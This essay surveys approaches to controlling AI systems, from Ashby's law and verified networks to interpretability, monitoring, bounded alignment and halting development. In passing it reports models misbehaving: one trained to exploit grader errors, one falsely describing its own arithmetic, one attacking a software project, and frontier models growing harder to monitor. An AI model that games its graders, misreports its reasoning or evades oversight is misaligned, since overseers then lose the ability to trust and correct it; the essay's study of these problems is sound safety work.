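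Researchers can forecast or test a property of a network only if someone has thought to measure it. They had plotted the loss of language models for years before 2025, but they had no curve for how training on faulty code would affect a model's answers about Hitler.

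## Control without complete specification

The model that praised Hitler after training on faulty code surprised researchers, but they could still stop using it or train it back to normal. Failing to predict a machine's behavior therefore doesn't always mean losing control of it. People were working out what control requires long before chatbots existed.

### Ashby's law

W. Ross Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) treats control as a game. The first move is a disturbance from the environment, such as a gust of wind. The regulator detects it and selects a response, and the two moves together determine the outcome.

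Suppose a clock hand should point to 12. A disturbance can leave it at any of the 12 hours, and the regulator can turn it back by 0, 4 or 8 hours. If the hand is at 5, the regulator can turn it back four hours to 1. If it is at 10, the regulator can turn it back eight hours to 2. The regulator can always bring the hand to 12, 1, 2 or 3, which reduces the 12 disturbances to four outcomes. Each response moves different hours to different places, so any one outcome can come from at most three disturbances, one for each response. No strategy can therefore leave fewer than 12/3 = 4 outcomes.

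Ashby called the general result the law of requisite variety. If a regulator has r responses and faces d disturbances, at least d/r outcomes remain possible, as long as no single response gives the same outcome for two different disturbances. To return the hand to 12 every time, the regulator would need all 12 responses. The law follows from counting the outcomes in a table of disturbances and responses, so it applies equally to analog, digital and living regulators, and no new circuit or material can get round it.

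Ashby counted disturbances and responses, not parts, although Dyson states the law as a requirement that a control system be as complex as the system it controls. If any time between 12 and 3 is good enough, a regulator with three responses has complete control of the clock. The environment may also absorb some of the disturbances. Ashby's example is a tortoise's shell, which makes many kinds of blows and bites harmless without the tortoise having to choose a response. If each of the regulator's three responses gave the same outcome for four of the 12 disturbances, the minimum number of outcomes would fall to 12/(4 × 3), or one.

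Ashby also denied that a system's size is what makes it hard to regulate. Suppose a draught, sunshine or a cold flask disturbs a water bath each minute. Over 400 minutes there are 3^400 possible sequences of disturbances, or about 7 × 10^190. A regulator with one correct response to each kind of disturbance can handle every sequence by reusing the same three rules.

The law still sets limits. In one of Ashby's exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can vary its movements by a million bits of information a day. Ten signallers each send the general 60 letters a minute for eight hours, at two bits a letter. That comes to 576,000 bits a day, less than 6% of the ten million needed to follow everything. The general may still do well if the divisions move in patterns, for instance because they have to stay on the roads. Ashby thought that when a regulator can't be improved,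 it can succeed only if such a constraint is found.

Ashby and Roger Conant later came closer to Dyson's version with a theorem that they claimed showed every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, note that researchers in artificial life have built many systems that work with no apparent model. They prove a broader theorem, in which an observer can interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment. But the observer attributes this model to the regulator, and the model may be trivial. A theorem of this kind doesn't imply that people must build a copy of a system to control it.

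### Holding a system that nobody can forecast

In Ashby's game the regulator detects the disturbance before it responds, as a mouse does when it runs for its hole at the sight of a cat. A thermostat responds to a cold flask placed in the water only when the water starts to cool. Ashby pointed out that this kind of regulator can never be perfect, because if it kept the temperature exactly constant it would have nothing to react to. It works by allowing small errors and using them to prevent large ones.

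Feedback can control even chaotic systems. Freeman Dyson, George Dyson's father, said in 1985 that chaotic motion is generally "neither predictable nor controllable", and that John von Neumann had been wrong to think small pushes in the right places could steady it. In 1990, three physicists showed how to do almost exactly what von Neumann had hoped. *The Control of Dynamical Systems* (Dubé and Després, 2000) explains the method with a chaotic rule that replaces x with 3.8x(1 − x).

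If x is exactly 14/19, or about 0.7368, it stays there. But any small error grows by a factor of about 1.8 at each step, so an error of 0.0001 exceeds 0.1 after about 12 steps. The controller measures x and slightly changes the number 3.8 for one step. If x is 0.0001 too high, changing 3.8 to 3.8009 brings the next value to within a hundred-thousandth of the target. The controller then measures again, without having to predict where x would have gone if left alone.

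Dubé and Després used changes of at most 0.1% to hold the rule at this value for 2,000 steps, and then to make it cycle through two, four, five and seven values in turn. But the controller can only hold the system to patterns it could already follow, and only once the motion comes close to one of them. Noise can also make it lose control. Researchers had hoped to control brain activity this way too, but Dubé and Després report that scepticism had replaced the early euphoria.

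A controller also needs enough information. Touchette and Lloyd prove in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* that each bit of information a controller gathers about a system lets it remove at most one bit of uncertainty beyond what it could remove without that information. The information must also arrive in time. A bath that is one degree too cold does no harm, but if an AI agent deletes an archive before anyone knows it might, the discovery comes too late to save the archive. When the first error could be a disaster, people need to act on the threat before the error occurs, or build a passive barrier like the tortoise's shell.

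### Proving that a system stays within limits

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues want mathematical assurance before an AI system acts. They ask for a model of how the system's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier to prove that, if the model is right, the system will meet the specification, or at least that the probability of a violation is below some figure.

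In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro call mathematical proofs of safety the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. Under their proposal, powerful AI systems would write programs along with proofs that the programs are safe, and hardware would be built to run only programs with valid proofs. People could then check the proofs instead of trusting the machine. However intelligent a machine is, it cannot do what a sound proof rules out, but it may find a way to do harm that the proof doesn't cover.

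Dyson calls provably "good" AI a myth. Whether he is right depends on how much "good" includes. Suppose a neural network controls an insulin pump, and engineers fit a valve that can't pass more than two units an hour. They can prove, without understanding the network, that the patient will never receive more than 48 units a day. But two units an hour may be too much for a patient who has skipped lunch and too little for one who has an infection. To prove that the network will keep the patient healthy, the engineers would need a reliable model of the patient's body and habits. The valve is still useful, but Dyson's claim is plausible for "good" in this wider sense.

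Engineers can also prove limits on a network's outputs. For example, a unit with weights of 2 and −3 turns inputs of 0.5 and 0.2 into a sum of 0.4. If each input can vary by up to 0.05, the sum must lie between 0.15 and 0.65, so two short calculations cover infinitely many inputs. A verifier passes such ranges from layer to layer. If the lowest possible score for "cat" is above the highest possible score for "dog", no change of up to that size in the picture's inputs can make the network score "dog" higher than "cat".

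The ranges tend to become too wide from layer to layer. If a later unit receives this sum by two routes and subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0, but the ranges alone allow anything from −0.5 to 0.5. A verifier can get tighter ranges by splitting the problem into two cases, one in which a unit passes on its sum and one in which it passes on zero. With 50 undecided units, there may be up to 2^50 cases, or about 10^15.

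Researchers compare their verifiers in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part in 2025, with 16 regular and nine extended sets of problems. The next round, held in Lisbon, again compared the tools' speed and how well they handle larger networks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). One of the field's standard test cases is a family of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each of these networks has only 300 units, whereas large language models have billions of weights.

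Faster verifiers would still need an exact statement of what to prove. In the competition, each problem comes with a file containing that statement, but nobody can write such a file for "gives no bad medical advice".

Modelling the world may be even harder. A model of some of Paul Layzell's evolved circuits would have had to include a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. An agent that sends e-mail affects the world through the people who read it, and no one can list all their possible reactions. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for uncertain models, and a model can be deliberately pessimistic. Guarantees based on a pessimistic model are more likely to hold, but they also rule out many harmless actions. So far the most impressive proofs, such as those about the seL4 and xv6 kernels, concern what happens inside a computer, where engineers can describe the surroundings almost completely.

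### Looking inside the model

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that it was unacceptable for people to be ignorant of how such powerful networks work. He hoped for a test, similar to a medical scan, that would reveal a model's tendency to deceive or seek power before its release. Anthropic aimed for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, to detect most problems reliably by 2027. Amodei feared that this might be too late, since he thought enormously capable systems could arrive in 2026 or 2027.

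In control theory, a state is unobservable if a controller's measurements can never reveal it. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, points out that a controller can't make use of such a state. A digital network has no unobservable states in this strict sense, because its owner can read every weight and every unit's output. But the numbers mean little to a person. A single unit in a language model typically responds to many unrelated things.

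Researchers train a second network to break a language model's activity down into "features", each of which responds mostly to one recognisable thing. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how features affect one another as a model works out its answer. When the model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, features for Texas became active before it answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced those features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Changing one step and correctly predicting the effect gives much better evidence than a correlation.

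Tracing can also show that a model's explanation of its own method is false. To add 36 and 59, the model used one set of features to estimate the total and another to work out that the last digit was 5. When it was asked how it got 95, its answer described carrying the 1, the method taught in school.

But Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those explanations left out part of the computation. A prompt of a few dozen words could take a person hours to analyse, while an agent that works for a day may read and write millions of words. Automation can help with the volume, but someone then has to decide how far to trust its analysis.

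Catching a serious fault may not require a complete explanation. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues secretly trained a model to exploit known errors in the system that graded it, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). Three teams succeeded, and the fourth was the only one without access to the model's weights and training data. The result suggests that outsiders with full access can find things that ordinary users would miss. It doesn't show how well interpretability would work by itself, because the successful teams also searched the training data and questioned the model. A hidden aim that nobody had planted might be harder to find, since no one would know it was there.

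### Testing and monitoring

Outside evaluators can show that a model is dangerous by catching it once, as the UK AI Security Institute did in July 2026 when a model attacked a real software project. They can't show by testing alone that a model will never attempt such an attack, but they can often show that it is unable to carry one out. If specialists have trained a model to break into a well-defended server and it still fails, the server's owner doesn't have to worry much about whether it would try, though the next model may succeed.

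Evaluators can also measure how often a safeguard works. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier et al., 2026) reports that the earliest language models refused almost no harmful requests, while contemporary ones refuse more than 97%. Nobody programmed these refusals case by case, so the improvement is good evidence that people can influence behaviour they haven't specified. A 97% refusal rate would still do little to stop a determined person. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of success, someone who reworded a request 100 times would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

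A model's owner can monitor its actions after release. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, 100 of them harmful. An automatic monitor flags 95% of the harmful actions and 1% of the harmless ones. It will raise about 10,100 alarms a day, of which 95 are genuine. If staff have time to check 500 randomly chosen alarms, they will find about five harmful actions.

The staff are in much the same position as Ashby's general, and a constraint would help them too. If only 400 of the million actions can't be undone, such as large payments or deleting backups, the company can make the agents wait for approval before each of those. The staff can then check every irreversible action in advance and reverse any others that the monitor catches. This works without predicting the agents, as long as somebody correctly identifies which actions are irreversible.

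Monitoring also depends on what the monitor can see. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute warned that frontier models are getting harder to oversee. Developers have relied heavily on reading the reasoning that models write down, and the institute says other methods cannot yet fully replace this. Losing written reasoning would be serious because it is one of the few sources that can reveal a plan before the model carries it out. Without it, supervisors would more often have to respond after the model had acted.

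### Settling for bounded alignment

In *Bounded Alignment* (2025), the engineer Ali Minai argues that complete alignment is the wrong goal. Under bounded alignment, an agent's behaviour is "almost always acceptable" to almost all the people it affects, though not necessarily the best possible. Minai thinks people should expect no more of artificial general intelligence than they do of well-behaved humans and trained animals.

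Minai argues that safety and usefulness conflict. A robot attendant in a nursing home will meet situations that nobody listed in advance, so it has to set its own subgoals, improvise and keep learning. Those abilities would also let it deceive or disobey people. Without those abilities, it would keep making bad choices or asking for instructions.

The conflict is real but probably less general than Minai suggests. A sheepdog that stops at the whistle is more useful to the shepherd than one that doesn't. Language models can complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, usually with weights that stay fixed while they work, although Minai also lists self-motivation and lifelong learning among the requirements for any useful general agent.

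Minai expects the other approaches to fail with more advanced agents. Interpretability gives only indirect and incomplete information, and may become impractical when agents keep learning by themselves. Monitoring works only if people have anticipated how an agent can go wrong. Off-switches would be futile, because millions of small, self-contained agents will be operating freely in the world. This last point is a prediction about what companies will choose to build. Most of today's powerful models run in data centres whose owners can cut the power, and a government could require that arrangement to continue.

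The paper's criticism of current training is more persuasive. Developers first train a model on vast amounts of text and only then teach it to behave, which Minai compares to civilising an adult who grew up among wolves. The model that praised Hitler fits this comparison, although a little harmless training restored its good behaviour. Minai would teach values in stages from the start, as people do with children, and would make agents more like animals so that humans could understand them better. Minai reports no experiment showing that this would work.

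The definition of bounded alignment also does not specify how bad the exceptions may be. If a billion agents each make 100 decisions a day and one decision in a million is unacceptable, they make 100,000 unacceptable decisions a day. Society could live with 100,000 rude e-mails but not with 100,000 poisonings. People tolerate imperfect behaviour from one another partly because a single person can do only limited damage, which may not be true of a very capable machine.

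### Relying on rival systems

Hector Zenil's group also considers perfect alignment unattainable, and proposes using the differences between AI systems as a safeguard. *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2025) describes an "ecosystem" of competing agents whose goals only partly overlap, so that no single agent can dominate. People could side with whichever agents were friendliest at the time. The group's proof that alignment is impossible is weak in the same way as other arguments from the halting problem and Rice's theorem, because it covers only methods that must work for every program, but the case for diversity doesn't depend on that proof.

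One argument for using many diverse agents is that the chance of all of them turning harmful at once falls exponentially with their number. If each of ten agents independently has a 10% chance of turning harmful, the chance that all ten do is one in ten billion, but the chance that at least one does is about 65%. Diversity therefore helps if the other agents can stop a harmful one. It could make things worse if one harmful agent can do great damage alone, for example by releasing a dangerous virus. The agents also may not be independent, since many of them learned from similar text. If there is a 1% chance that they all share a flaw that turns them harmful, adding more agents can't bring the chance of all of them turning harmful below 1%.

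To study how such agents influence one another, Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues had language models debate ethical questions. One question was how to end the exploitation of nature "even if it requires radical changes to human civilisation". A human provocateur joined a group of commercial models that included ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. In a group of models that anyone can download, the researchers instructed two to be provocative. They scored the stability of each speaker's opinions by combining changes in meaning (40%), complexity (30%) and emotional tone (30%), and counted a large enough drop in the score as a change of opinion.

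The commercial models seldom changed their opinions, and their comments never formed more than five clusters of meaning at once. The downloadable models changed theirs often and reached more than 12 clusters. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that open models are more diverse and that this makes the whole system more resilient. They also point out that a model that resists bad arguments may resist correction when it is wrong.

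The experiment gives little support to the proposal. One human provoked the first group and two models provoked the second, so the type of model may not explain the whole difference between the groups. A change of tone or topic can lower the stability score even if the speaker's opinion stays the same. More importantly, the models only talked, and none of them had to notice that another was doing harm and stop it. Some of the open models often agreed with the provocateurs, so a hostile agent might recruit its neighbours instead of being held back by them.

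Having several different overseers seems safer than creating diversity by deliberately building misaligned machines. Laukkonen and colleagues want many legitimate centres of oversight instead of a single institution.

### Not building it

Yampolskiy thinks no method will give people safe control of a machine much more intelligent than they are. *On Controllability of AI* illustrates this with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. A car that takes orders literally would stop in the middle of the motorway. A more sensible one would pull over at the first safe place. A car that understands its passenger would drive on to the next rest stop, and one that acts entirely on its own judgement might go to a gym because the passenger needs the exercise. Each successive car protects the passenger better from badly worded orders but makes more of the decision itself.

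Most passengers would gladly accept the second car, so a little delegation isn't much of a loss. Yampolskiy is concerned about machines that know far more than their users, who couldn't tell a helpful detour from a harmful one. In his 2024 book, *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*, he concluded that nobody should develop such AI without proof that it can be controlled.

The mathematics Yampolskiy cites in *On Controllability of AI* doesn't establish that control is impossible. He applies Ashby's law and Conant and Ashby's theorem to advanced AI, but a regulator can satisfy both without matching the whole system's complexity. Still, a failed impossibility proof doesn't show that anyone can control such a machine. Yampolskiy has a good reason to put the burden of proof on developers, because control through feedback depends on being able to correct failures. People learned to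 make aircraft safe by investigating crashes, but they could not learn that way from a machine whose first serious failure left nobody able to correct it.

Stopping development is also a problem of control, with companies and governments as the system to be regulated. They have strong reasons to continue, and each may fear that the others will. The enormous data centres needed to train the largest models are hard to hide, which would help regulators. This would help less if new methods made powerful models much cheaper to train.

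### Disagreements about facts and about risk

Some of these disputes are empirical. Researchers could test whether AI-written proofs can extend from operating systems to machines that work among people, and whether interpretability methods can find hidden aims that no one planted. They could also measure how independent different models' failures are. Two models that each fail on 1% of cases will both fail on about one case in 10,000 if their failures are independent, but if they fail on nearly all the same cases, the second model adds almost no protection.

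Other disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Minai writes that people may be as unable to constrain much more intelligent machines as chimpanzees are to constrain people, and that we must either live with this risk or hope that such machines never arrive. Yampolskiy could accept nearly all of this, but he wants people to prevent the machines from arriving. Tegmark and Omohundro also demand proof, but they disagree with Yampolskiy about whether anyone can provide it. Amodei and the evaluators would accept evidence that falls short of proof, as regulators do when they approve a new drug.

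Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues are calmer partly because they think AI is unlikely to develop ambitions of its own and expect most of the harm to come from people who misuse it. This is another disagreement about facts, so evidence could change their minds. But evidence alone may not settle what level of risk is acceptable. Two people who agree that a machine has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe can still disagree about whether to build it. One may expect it to cure diseases that kill millions, while the other may think no company has the right to risk everyone else's lives.
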